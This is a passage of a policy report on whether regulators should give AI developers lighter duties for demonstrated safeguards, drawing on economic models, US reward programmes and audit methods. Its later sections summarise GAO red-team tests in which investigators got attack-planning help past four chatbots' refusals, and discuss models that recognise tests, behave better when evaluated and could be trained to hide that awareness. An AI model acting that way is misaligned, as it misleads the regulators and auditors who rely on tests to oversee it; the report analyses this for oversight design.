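A regulator can also offer fewer inspections instead of lighter duties. The economist Winston Harrington published a model of this in 1988 to explain why many firms obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into a trusted group, which it inspects rarely, and a watched group, which it inspects often and fines more heavily. A trusted firm caught breaking the rules moves to the watched group, and it can return if inspectors later find it obeying them.

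Suppose, using invented figures, that obeying the rules costs a firm $4 million a year and the law caps fines at $3 million. Even if the regulator inspected every firm every year, this firm would rather pay the fine. Now suppose the regulator sorts firms into two groups. A watched firm is inspected every year and fined $3 million if it breaks the rules, while a trusted firm has a one-in-ten chance of inspection and a $1 million fine. A watched firm that keeps breaking the rules pays $6 million over two years. If it obeys for the first year, it spends $4 million and returns to the trusted group, where breaking the rules costs an expected $0.1 million a year, for a two-year total of $4.1 million. The prospect of leaving the watched group therefore gives the firm a financial reason to obey for a year, even though the fine alone is too small to do so.

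The weakness is that a firm in the trusted group saves $4 million a year by breaking the rules, so it breaks them until inspectors catch it, which takes about ten years on average. It then obeys for one year before breaking them again. Over the long run, it obeys in about one year out of eleven. Firms with low compliance costs may obey in both groups, and firms with very high costs never obey.

The model assumes that an inspection always reveals whether a firm is obeying, and that firms care about costs several years ahead. It supports credit because lighter inspection can reward firms even when fines are low. But it rewards them by letting them be careless. That may be tolerable for a factory whose lapse causes a little extra pollution, but much less so for a developer whose lapse lets through one very serious attack. A regulator could reduce the problem by inspecting trusted firms at random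 more often, but that would make the reward smaller.

### Rewards and punishments in a race

Developers also compete on speed. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled a race between pairs of developers drawn from a population of 100. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and hold its speed at 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed s. The winner takes a prize far larger than its earnings during the race. A winner that skipped precautions has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

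In the model, p is the risk of disaster from skipping precautions, and s is how many times as fast reckless developers move. When the prize is large, careful development is better for the group if p > 1 − 1/s, but it spreads without help only if p > 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, those limits are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, speed is better than precaution for both the group and the individual developer. Between the limits, developers skip precautions even though they would all do better by taking them. Above 78%, the danger alone is enough to make them careful.

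Han and colleagues then let careful developers give up some of their own speed to slow down a reckless rival or speed up a careful one. In the middle range, punishment usually reduced unsafe behaviour at least as much as reward did. Reward did better only when the rewarding developer gave up a lot of speed and its rival gained much more, as when it gave up 1.5 units to give its rival 3. But in the low-risk range, strong punishment suppressed fast development that the model counts as worthwhile, and reward did not. They conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that punishment may be stronger when the risk is clearly high.

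This conclusion applies only partly to credit. In the model, rewards come from rival developers, and those who reward others do worse than careful developers who don't, so rewarding stays rare. A government would not have that problem. Lighter duties might well speed up a careful developer, as rewards do in the model, but the model has no regulator that must judge who was careful. It also counts only developers' losses. If a disaster hurt the public too, speed would be worth the risk in a narrower range of cases, so punishing too much would do less harm.

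### Audits, fines and subsidies

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied a company that provides a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider invests in safety training and agrees on fees with each business. The businesses then add their own safety training before competing for customers. Accidents cost the businesses money, and more safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

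Competition pushes the businesses to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest less than the industry would want, because the fees don't repay it for all the benefit that its work brings to others. Tsoy then compares three remedies:

- Audits that enforce a minimum level of safety do not lower total investment and can raise it, but a strict minimum cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market.
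- Higher fines for accidents raise investment and cut profits.
- Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but need public money.

Credit given to a model's developer could mostly move safety work to it from its business customers. This follows from a result in which each business wants a certain total amount of safety training and supplies whatever the developer has not. Suppose that total is 100 units and the developer supplies 30, so each business adds 70. If credit persuades the developer to supply 50, each business cuts its own share to 50, and the total is still 100. Safety improves only if the developer supplies more than 100. The shift would save effort, because one company would do once what many were doing separately, but the developer's extra spending would overstate the gain in safety.

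Tsoy assumes that audits work perfectly, which removes the problem of imitation, and leaves out catastrophic risks. The model covers errors such as bad advice or offensive replies, which lose customers for the business using the AI. When the victims are strangers, a business has less reason to make up for what the provider leaves undone, so credit for a developer's protection against cyberattacks would probably cause less of this shifting. The welfare measure in the main results also omits direct harm to consumers from accidents, so the warnings about strict audits concern lost profits more than safety.

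### An auction for regulatory rewards

In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) prove mathematically that developers facing only a minimum standard will do no more than meet it, and they propose a contest to encourage developers to exceed it. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety and bars any model below it from release. It then pairs the remaining models at random, and the developer of the safer model in each pair wins an extra reward, such as a tax credit or a faster review. Economists call this an all-pay auction because developers pay for their safety work whether they win or lose.

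A developer that values the extra reward at v should spend, beyond the cost of reaching the minimum,

v × F(v) − the area under F from 0 to v,

where F(v) is the share of developers that value the reward at v or less. If developers' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $8 million, this comes to v²/16 in millions. A developer that values the reward at $4 million spends an extra $1 million, and one that values it at $8 million spends an extra $4 million. The average is about $1.3 million each. In a typical pair, the two developers spend $2.7 million between them to compete for a reward that the winner values at $5.3 million, so the regulator gives up about $2 of reward for each $1 of extra safety spending. A developer like A has to keep spending to hold on to its advantage.

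Bornstein and colleagues report that the contest raised compliance by 20% and participation by 15% compared with a bare minimum standard. These gains come from simulations in which developers follow the formula and their valuations are drawn from assumed distributions, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it on firms. The model requires a single score for safety, a cost that always rises with the score, and assessors whose test data resemble the developers' own. Bornstein and colleagues note that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, already grades AI companies by averaging experts' judgments, but defending a grade in court when a tax credit depends on it would be much harder than publishing one.

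Half the models that meet the minimum win the contest, even if all of them are poorly protected or all are excellent. This does little harm when the prize is a tax credit, but if the prize were less testing, the regulator would monitor half the models less closely regardless of the risk that remained. With only a handful of leading developers, they might also agree informally not to spend much above the minimum.

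### A subsidy paid in lost oversight

Unlike a subsidy, relief takes no money from the treasury, but the public loses whatever the waived duties would have achieved. In the example of A, B and C, a government could instead have paid $8 million to each developer that met the standard. A and B would have behaved the same way, at a cost to taxpayers of $16 million. This comparison is an inference, because none of the four models counts the public's loss from relief.

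Suppose B's new safeguards prevent $9 million of expected harm a year. If the waived duties would have prevented $3 million of harm at each of the two credited developers, the public loses $6 million of protection but is still $3 million better off, and the firms save the cost of the duties. If the duties would have prevented $5 million at each, the public loses $10 million of protection and ends up $1 million worse off, although B's spending is the same. The break-even point is $4.5 million per developer. A cash subsidy would have kept the full $9 million gain in either case, because the duties would have stayed in place. It would also have appeared in a budget that legislators vote on, unlike the value of the waived tests.

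Relief has one advantage over a subsidy. Waiving a duty that costs a firm $8 million and prevents almost no harm removes unnecessary work, while a subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to firms. The burden argument rests on duties like this, but published estimates suggest that they cost closer to €1 million per model than $8 million, which is too little to make B invest. To reach $8 million, a legislator would probably have to waive the more expensive work of testing and securing models, or allow developers to release models before that work is done.

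## What earlier reward programmes did for workplaces, pollution and data security

American regulators and legislators have offered firms lighter treatment for good conduct since 1982, so there is practical experience as well as models to help judge whether such rewards produce improvements that wouldn't have happened anyway. Several of their programmes mainly enrolled firms that were already doing much of what the regulator wanted. The clearest evidence of improvement comes from a policy that cut penalties for firms that reported their own violations.

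| Programme | What a firm had to show | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Protection Programs (from 1982) | A safety management system and fairly low injury rates | No routine inspections |
| Performance Track (2000–2009) | An environmental management system, an acceptable compliance record, public outreach and goals beyond the law | Low priority for inspections, less paperwork, publicity |
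| EPA Audit Policy (from 1995) | That it had found, reported and fixed its own violation | A smaller penalty |
| Ohio's data-breach law (from 2018) | A written security programme that follows a recognised framework | A defence in lawsuits after a breach |
| Responsible Care (from the late 1980s) | A commitment to the chemical industry's own code | Nothing from the regulator |

### Separating improvement from enrolment

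Members of a voluntary programme often have better records than the average firm in their industry. This gap doesn't prove that the programme works, though agencies like to cite it as proof. Suppose an industry averages 4 injuries a year for every 100 workers. A factory with a rate of 2 joins the programme and still has a rate of 2 five years later. Its rate is 50% below average, but the programme didn't lower it. Economists call this problem self-selection, because firms choose whether to join, and those that do already differ from those that don't.

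A better study follows members and similar non-members over the same period and calculates

effect = change among members − change among similar non-members.

If the injury rate fell from 3.0 to 2.0 among a programme's members and from 3.0 to 2.4 among non-members, the programme's estimated effect is a fall of 0.4, not 1.0. This estimate can still mislead, because a factory that has just hired a good safety manager may both join and have fewer injuries because of her. Choosing members by lottery would remove the problem. Researchers used a similar method to study pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, but none of the American agencies chose members this way.

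### Fewer inspections for safe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces, runs the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP). In 2015 OSHA had about 2,200 inspectors for some 8 million workplaces. It created VPP partly so that inspectors could spend their time on dangerous sites instead of safe ones, which is an application of the accuracy argument for credit. OSHA exempts members from routine inspections but still inspects after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint.

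In *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, a study of VPP and Performance Track, Coglianese and Nash estimate that applying takes about 200 hours. A site review follows, usually lasting four days. The injury test is less demanding. Since 2003, a site has passed if its average injury rate over three years is lower than its industry's average in any one of those years. The petroleum industry's rate was 2.5 in 1999, 3.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in 2001. Under the current rule, a refinery averaging 3.6 over that period would have passed, although its rate was about 40% higher than the industry's three-year average. Four of OSHA's regional offices approved between 83% and 99% of applicants. These figures may overstate their leniency, since OSHA lets unsuitable applicants withdraw before the site review.

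In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed OSHA's voluntary programmes and concluded that they "appear to have yielded many positive outcomes", according to EHS Today's *VPPPA Supports GAO Recommendations for VPP*. GAO relied partly on employers and workers at nine sites who said injuries had fallen. It recommended a proper evaluation, and OSHA hired the polling company Gallup to measure, among other things, how injuries changed as sites moved from first applying to full membership. Gallup sent a questionnaire to every site in the federally run programme, but only 34% completed it. Nobody checked their figures or compared them with those from sites outside the programme.

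GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) rejected the Gallup study as unreliable and examined how OSHA responded to deaths at member sites. Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 VPP sites. OSHA let 17 of those sites stay in the programme until their next scheduled review and put five on a one-year conditional status. Another five left voluntarily, and OSHA had not yet reviewed the other three. One site that stayed had three separate fatal accidents. Another stayed in Star, the programme's top level, after inspectors found ten violations connected with a death, seven of them serious.

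GAO also found that 12% of sites had at least one three-year injury rate above their industry's average. One reported a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. Sites reported these rates themselves, and in 35% of the sampled sites with usable data, the figures did not match what OSHA's reviewers had recorded for the same period. One site reported no injuries when its actual rate was 1.7. Some employees told GAO that managers used the injury requirement to press workers not to report accidents. Rewarding sites for a self-reported number can therefore make that number less accurate, and any AI scheme that relies on developers to count their own incidents could have the same problem.

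The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) still judged OSHA's controls insufficient to keep only exemplary sites in the programme. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient*, 13% of members had above-average injury rates or citations for violations, and OSHA's policy allowed a site with high injury rates to stay for up to six years. The Office of Inspector General (2017) later examined 23 members that had reported a death or catastrophe since July 2013 and found that OSHA had followed up properly on all of them. But it could not confirm that OSHA had heard about every accident involving contract workers.

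OSHA's own evidence for the programme is still a comparison with industry averages. *Voluntary Protection Programs*, OSHA's evaluation for 2024, reports that injury rates at 1,006 member sites outside construction were 53% below average, and rates of more serious injuries were 59% below. OSHA calculates that these sites avoided 3,605 injuries, which assumes that they would have had average injury rates without the programme. Since OSHA requires low rates for entry, some gap would exist even if membership changed nothing. The figures therefore don't show whether the programme's effect was large, small or zero.

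VPP has not clearly freed inspectors for dangerous workplaces either. Membership more than doubled between 2003 and 2008, from 1,039 sites to 2,174, while OSHA's national office set its regions annual targets for new members. GAO warned that this expansion left fewer resources for checking other workplaces, because staff had to review applications and monitor members. An agency that measures success by the number of members also has a reason to keep those that no longer meet its standards.

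### Recognition for cleaner factories

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) modelled Performance Track on VPP and called it the "gold standard" among its voluntary partnerships. Each member chose two to four environmental goals that went beyond the law, such as using less water, and had three years to pursue them. Members were supposed to get fewer routine inspections, less frequent reporting of some air pollution and permission to store hazardous waste for longer.

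The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, evaluated the programme in *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007). Of 30 sampled members that had completed a three-year cycle, only two had met all their goals, and the others most commonly met half. EPA staff replied that they encouraged members to set goals they might miss. This is a reasonable way to encourage ambition but a poor basis for granting relief, because the rules said that missing a goal was not grounds for removal. Across a wider sample of 40 members, performance improved by an average of 16% from the starting point, though five members got worse.

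The inspector general also compared members with their industries:

- Of the 35 sampled facilities with inspection records, 22 beat their industry's average on every measure of compliance, and 13 did worse on at least one.
- Of the 27 that reported toxic releases, 22 released less than their industry's average and five released more.
- Four of those 27 increased their toxic releases after joining, by an average of about 587,000 pounds each.
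- Five of the 40 facilities, including two chemical plants, had not had an inspection in the past five years.

Most members were therefore better than average, but the inspector general had no data to show whether the programme had made them so, and concluded that their progress on their goals could not be credited to membership. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and Jennifer Nash, a researcher at Harvard, studied the question through case studies that matched members with similar facilities outside the programme and a large survey of both groups. EPA paid for part of their research. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash 2014) found no evidence that members were top performers. Members differed from non-members mostly in that they liked dealing with government and community groups. In interviews, managers said it had been easy to join because they were already doing much of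 what EPA asked for, which is a sign of low additionality.

Performance Track is a weaker test of lighter regulation than it appears, because much of the promised relief never arrived. States carry out most environmental inspections, and only 11 of 57 states and territories made members a low priority for inspection. Federal inspections of members declined, but state inspections largely didn't. Members mostly received a certificate and publicity, so the results are better evidence about the effects of recognition than about the effects of waiving duties.

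EPA closed the programme in March 2009, early in the Obama administration, when it had 547 members. Coglianese and Nash say it ended because it did not hold members consistently to its standards and attracted too few of them to matter. Several members had long lists of violations, which was embarrassing for a programme that advertised leadership. One had 20 formal enforcement actions in five years. By August 2006 EPA had not asked any facility to leave because of violations.

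### Bigger rewards and fewer members

Performance Track's managers repeatedly tried to attract members by offering more relief. Environmental groups objected that entry standards were too low to justify it, and EPA made only modest changes, such as letting some members inspect their hazardous-waste tanks monthly instead of daily or weekly. Coglianese and Nash argue that most such programmes will have the same problem, because an agency that gives a valuable reward to an undeserving firm invites criticism. The agency therefore raises the entry standard along with the reward, and the higher standard discourages firms more than the reward attracts them.

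The EPA's 33/50 Program, which preceded Performance Track, asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It required only a letter of commitment, and nearly 1,300 companies joined. Performance Track had a 29-page application and about 550 members. Project XL, another earlier EPA programme, came closest of the three to strict credit, because the EPA would consider waiving almost any rule for a company that could show better environmental results without it. Each waiver required negotiation with regulators and community groups, followed by a formal rule for that one site. Intel's agreement took 100 meetings of four to six hours each. Only about 50 projects went ahead.

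Coglianese and Nash found a similar pattern across 29 EPA programmes, but the evidence is rough. The largest, SunWise, taught schools about sun exposure and had some 13,000 members, while Sustainable Futures offered relief from chemical testing rules and had eight. Part of the difference is that there are many more schools than chemical companies. Still, Project XL is a reason for caution about tailoring AI duties to each developer's safeguards. Regulators would have to negotiate the evidence, the relief and the objections separately for each company, and this could easily cost a developer more than the roughly €1 million in compliance costs that The Future Society estimated for a large model.

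### Smaller penalties for firms that report themselves

EPA's Audit Policy rewards a firm for how it handles a particular violation, not for its general record. An environmental penalty usually has two parts, the money the firm saved by breaking the law and a punitive amount based on the seriousness of the violation. Under the policy, EPA can still collect the savings, but it waives the entire punitive amount if the firm found the violation through its own regular audits, reported it within 21 days, normally fixed it within 60 days and took steps to prevent it happening again. If the firm met the other conditions but found the violation by chance, EPA waives 75% of the punitive amount. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

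Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by neglecting a filter and faces a punitive penalty of $500,000. If an inspector finds the problem, the factory owes both amounts, or $700,000. If its own audit finds the problem, it owes only the $200,000 it saved. If an employee finds it by chance, the factory owes $325,000. It repays the $200,000 in every case, so it can't profit by breaking the law and then confessing.

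Michael Toffel and Jodi Short tested the policy in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) by comparing plants that reported their own violations with similar plants that hadn't. Regulators inspected the self-reporting plants less often afterwards. Those plants also improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment appears to have been deserved. This comparison is stronger evidence than anything OSHA has produced for VPP, but it can't rule out that better management led plants both to report violations and to clean up. Even then, the regulator would have learned something true about a plant from its report, which is what the separation argument for credit requires.

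Their other work on the policy shows when firms come forward and when they keep their promises. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. In their 2010 study of plants covered by the Clean Air Act, plants that promised to police themselves were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants with poor records, and those that promised under an explicit threat of sanctions, were less likely to follow through. The reward did least for the firms that most needed to change, like developer C in the earlier example of three developers.

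### A defence after a data breach

A 2018 Ohio law gives companies an affirmative defence when people sue them for failing to prevent a data breach. To qualify, a company must have had and followed a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. How extensive the programme must be depends on the company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's version, also from 2021, protects companies only from punitive damages.

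These laws need no certifier. A company gets its reward only after something has gone wrong, when a court examines what the company was actually doing and the victims' lawyers can challenge the evidence. A written programme that nobody followed should fail that test. But a company can't know in advance whether a court will accept its programme, so the defence counts for less when managers decide how much to spend. An AI developer with many safety policies would face the same uncertainty.

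It is hard to measure how much Ohio's legal defence has improved security, because firms don't enrol and researchers have no list of members to compare with non-members. They could compare breaches in Ohio before and after 2018 with those in other states, but a company with better security also detects more breaches, and one with customers across the country can face lawsuits in many states. Hospitals and banks can use the defence by complying with federal security rules they already had to obey, so that part of the reward clearly adds nothing. The defence may have persuaded other firms to adopt a security framework, but no comparison like Toffel and Short's shows how many.

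### A code without sanctions

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984 and badly damaged the industry's reputation. The code offered no public reward, and in the period that Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied for a paper published in 2000, the association had no outside checks and did not expel members for poor performance. King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of some 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. Firms that polluted more than others in their sectors were more likely to be members, and members improved no faster than non-members and, by some measures, more slowly.

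The code attracted the opposite kind of firm from VPP, because it was most useful to firms that needed to repair their reputations. For the same reason, an AI certificate without inspections could attract Reedham before Castell.

### When gains appeared

Inspections continued wherever there is good evidence of improvement, but they weren't enough by themselves. Plants that regulators watched closely were the most likely to keep their promises under the Audit Policy. Most states kept inspecting Performance Track members as usual, yet members did no better than similar facilities, probably because joining required so little that was new.

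Penalties matter because a firm gains little by reporting a violation that nobody would find or punish. With the one-in-ten chance of discovery used in the earlier example, hiding a single violation would cost a developer at most $100,000 on average under California's SB 53, and far more under the EU's larger maximum fines.

Checks after admission caught failures that the application process had missed. EPA visited about a tenth of Performance Track's members each year, and its first visits often found inadequate management systems. Twenty-five facilities left, and EPA began requiring an independent assessment before entry. OSHA was much slower to act. Of the 1,421 sites that had left VPP by August 2015, OSHA had terminated 31 and asked 13 others to leave over injury rates. VPP's members resemble the trusted firms in Harrington's model, but OSHA seldom returns one to the watched group, so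 they lack much of the incentive to keep obeying the rules.

None of this proves that VPP would have produced gains if OSHA had expelled more members. No agency ran the same programme with and without strict removal, and the failures could have other causes. But regulators could easily set a trigger for suspension in advance, such as a workplace death or a serious jailbreak that a developer did not disclose, and give the decision to an office with no membership targets.

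### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

VPP has more than a thousand members, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. That is too few for a useful comparison of members with similar non-members, so regulators might run a credit scheme for a decade and still not know whether it had changed anything. OSHA has thousands of workplaces for every inspector, whereas a regulator with a few dozen AI developers to watch could examine all of them regularly if it had the staff. This weakens the case for waiving inspections to save the regulator's time.

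AI also changes too fast for the kind of safety record these programmes relied on. OSHA judges a site on three years of injuries and then reviews Star members every three to five years, which works tolerably for a paper mill that uses the same machines throughout. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps doubling about every six months, a developer's newest model will have taken about 64 times as much as its model from three years earlier. The old safety record would be for a weaker product that faced different attacks. Credit for AI safeguards would have to expire with each major model, and reapplying that often would add to the cost that kept firms out of Project XL.

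The worst AI harms would also be much rarer than workplace injuries. A factory with 500 workers may have ten injuries a year, enough to show whether its record is improving. If five credited developers went four years without a catastrophe, those 20 developer-years would still be statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a risk as high as 14% a year for each developer. The regulator would learn very little about whether the safeguards were good enough.

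Regulators could instead count smaller failures, such as jailbreaks that reached the public or accounts suspended too late, but such counts can mislead, as they did in oil refining. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The panel that investigated the company's American refineries concluded that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so reducing one need not reduce the other. A developer could likewise become very good at blocking everyday misuse without being any better protected against the theft of its weights.

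## Can a regulator tell a working safeguard from a well-presented one?

A regulator judging AI safeguards could repeat BP's mistake of treating one measure as evidence about another. A developer can prove that it has a filter, or that the filter passed a test, without proving that the filter stops people determined to get past it.

### What "demonstrated" would have to mean

A developer can offer evidence that a safeguard exists, that it works in tests or that it works in use. Reedham, the hypothetical developer whose usage logs nobody reads, could show that its monitoring exists by producing a written procedure and a contract for logging software. To show that the monitoring works in tests, it could hire testers to open accounts and behave like criminals, then count how many of those accounts its staff suspend. Showing that it works in use is harder, because Reedham would need to know how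 many real criminals it had missed.

AI developers often publish no evidence that they ran safety tests at all. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of 30 leading AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had formal safety and evaluation documents of their own.

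A safeguard can also visibly operate without stopping a determined user. In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would supply information useful for planning an attack. Safeguards on all four platforms responded by refusing requests, deleting material or suspending accounts. The investigators still obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, so the tests show that people could get past the safeguards but not how often they would.

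IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that two companies removed parts of the chat histories of GAO investigators who were testing chatbots. GAO could not determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

A regulator granting credit should therefore require more than a favourable test result before it treats a safeguard as "demonstrated". The developer would have to specify the system it tested, the attacks it tested against, the highest failure rate consistent with the results and the changes that would make the claim out of date. It might claim, for example, with 95% confidence, that the filter on its current service lets through fewer than one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind. That claim would hold until the developer changed the filter or the model. The evidence required should also depend on the reward, so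 a developer that wanted to stop testing would need evidence from actual use and some other way for the regulator to notice when the safeguard failed.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose testers send a filter 1,000 harmful requests, drawn at random and independent of one another, and it blocks them all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − p)^1000.

A filter that fails 0.3% of the time would still pass 1,000 trials without a failure about one time in twenty, so a clean run of that length cannot rule out that failure rate at the usual 95% confidence. If users later send 10 million requests like those in the test, up to 30,000 could get through. In general, the highest failure rate that a clean run cannot rule out is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

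| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | up to 300,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | up to 30,000 |
| 100,000 | about 0.003% | up to 300 |
| 3 million | about 0.0001% | up to 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures could be zero. Whether the limit is tolerable depends on the harm. Thirty thousand offensive jokes would be embarrassing, while a single failure might be too many if it gave a capable group the missing step in making a weapon. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10 million would take about 30 million trials without a failure. Software can run that many, but no team of experts could check whether each answer was dangerous, and software that grades the answers makes mistakes.

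### When attackers adapt

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the requests the filter will face in use. Trials in test sets often aren't independent. If testers produce 1,000 requests by rewording each of 50 attacks 20 times, and the reworded versions of each attack succeed or fail together, they have in effect run only 50 trials. The highest plausible failure rate is then almost 6%, about 20 times the figure the regulator would have calculated from 1,000 trials.

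Attackers cause a bigger problem because they choose what to send. Suppose each new approach has a 0.3% chance of getting past the filter. An attacker who tries 1,000 approaches has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it repeatedly and share it with others. The test then no longer represents the requests the filter receives, and the number of failures could far exceed 30,000, even though the testers were honest and their arithmetic was correct.

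In the GAO case, OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses under review on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. IBTimes UK notes that nobody independently verified this result. Even if it is accurate, it shows only that the old requests work less well on the new model. An investigator testing GPT-6 Astra afresh would have changed approach after each refusal.

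Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic made a related point in a paper of 13 November 2026. The company warned that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model may answer the first question properly, then give harmful information after the user gradually shifts the context.

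A regulator could instead measure the effort needed to defeat a safeguard, such as the hours a skilled team takes. This would not require independent trials, and it would be a more relevant measure, since a safeguard that takes three months to beat deters more people than one that takes an afternoon. But the result would depend heavily on the team, and the regulator would have to repeat the test as attackers improved. GAO cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

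### Benchmarks, and models that notice tests

Researchers first tried to measure safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a score. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with models' general capabilities and training compute, and found that about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with both. A developer could raise its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model, without any work on safety. A regulator that gave credit for those scores would be rewarding developers for the same computation that the threshold is based on as a warning sign.

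Models' scores for resisting a fixed list of attacks rose with general capability, but their scores for resisting attacks that adapt to the model were fairly weakly related to it. A developer is therefore unlikely to make its models much better at resisting adaptive attacks just by scaling them up, so a regulator can learn more about safety work from the adaptive-attack scores. More capable models tended to do worse on measures of weaponisation risk.

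Since then, researchers have moved towards longer conversations, human testers and simulated incidents. But some models can now recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) sets out a method for limiting the safety claims that developers may draw from such tests. It also acknowledges that publishing an audit method has a drawback, because a developer that knows which cues an auditor will look for can train the model to hide its awareness of being tested without changing its underlying behaviour. Credit would give the developer a financial reason to do this.

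### What an outside auditor could confirm

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reviewed how outsiders assess AI developers and concluded that there is not yet a way to confirm the companies' safety and security claims with confidence. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those with more access worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Each assessment also covered a single point in time, and companies often updated their systems without inviting evaluators back.

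Brundage works at AVERI, which is building the infrastructure for such audits, so he has an interest in finding that they are needed. But the paper's many co-authors, not all of whom endorse every claim, include Ball and staff of both Fathom and LawAI, who disagree about private certification.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

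| Level | Access the auditor needs | What the audit can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of querying one system, with its filters on and off, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with sample logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the areas sampled; hidden systems; skilled fraud |
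| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to models and records and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

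In January 2026 only limited audits were available. In one of the first, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. Brundage and colleagues expected moderate audits to be feasible by mid-2026, and thought that high and very high assurance might follow in 2027 if companies and governments invested soon. By their estimates, which they call very uncertain, a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a moderate one $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

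A limited audit would probably not catch Reedham, because the auditors would read a well-written description of the monitoring and accept most of it. In a moderate audit, they would sample the logs, interview the staff and learn that nobody reads the logs. A regulator would therefore need at least a moderate audit before giving credit for monitoring. But a moderate audit still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and that assumption becomes less reliable as the regulator offers more relief, because the company has more to gain from deception.

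Proving that a safeguard works could also cost a developer as much as it saves from lighter regulation. A moderate audit costs about €1 million, which is what The Future Society estimated for complying with draft EU duties on a large model. A developer is more likely to save money where the law requires an audit anyway, as it will in Illinois from 2028, or where one audit covers several models.

An auditor can also assess one system correctly and still misjudge the safety of the company as a whole. The developer may relax a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit, or it may have other versions with weaker protection. Strong filters on a public service are little use if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded research server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company and state the conditions under which a finding holds, so that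 it lapses automatically when those conditions change. Any regulatory credit based on the finding should lapse at the same time.

### Making careless firms stay away

A regulator that can't measure a safeguard well might still design the reward so that careless developers choose not to apply. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is possible. In its model, a provider pays an entry fee for a licence, and the licence's value depends on evidence the regulator gathers by testing the service from outside. The scheme works if every compliant provider expects to gain by entering and every non-compliant one expects, at best, to break even.

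In the simplest version, the licence is a bet on passing a test. A provider gains on average only if

its chance of passing > fee ÷ reward.

With a fee of €1 million and a reward of €20 million, non-compliant providers must have no more than a 5% chance of passing. If the test wrongly passes 10% of them, the regulator has to halve the reward or double the fee. In the earlier example of a $1 million imitation and an $8 million reward, the same rule gave a limit of 12.5%. The test's error rate therefore limits how generous credit can be. The provider also has the burden of proof, because the test starts by assuming that it doesn't comply.

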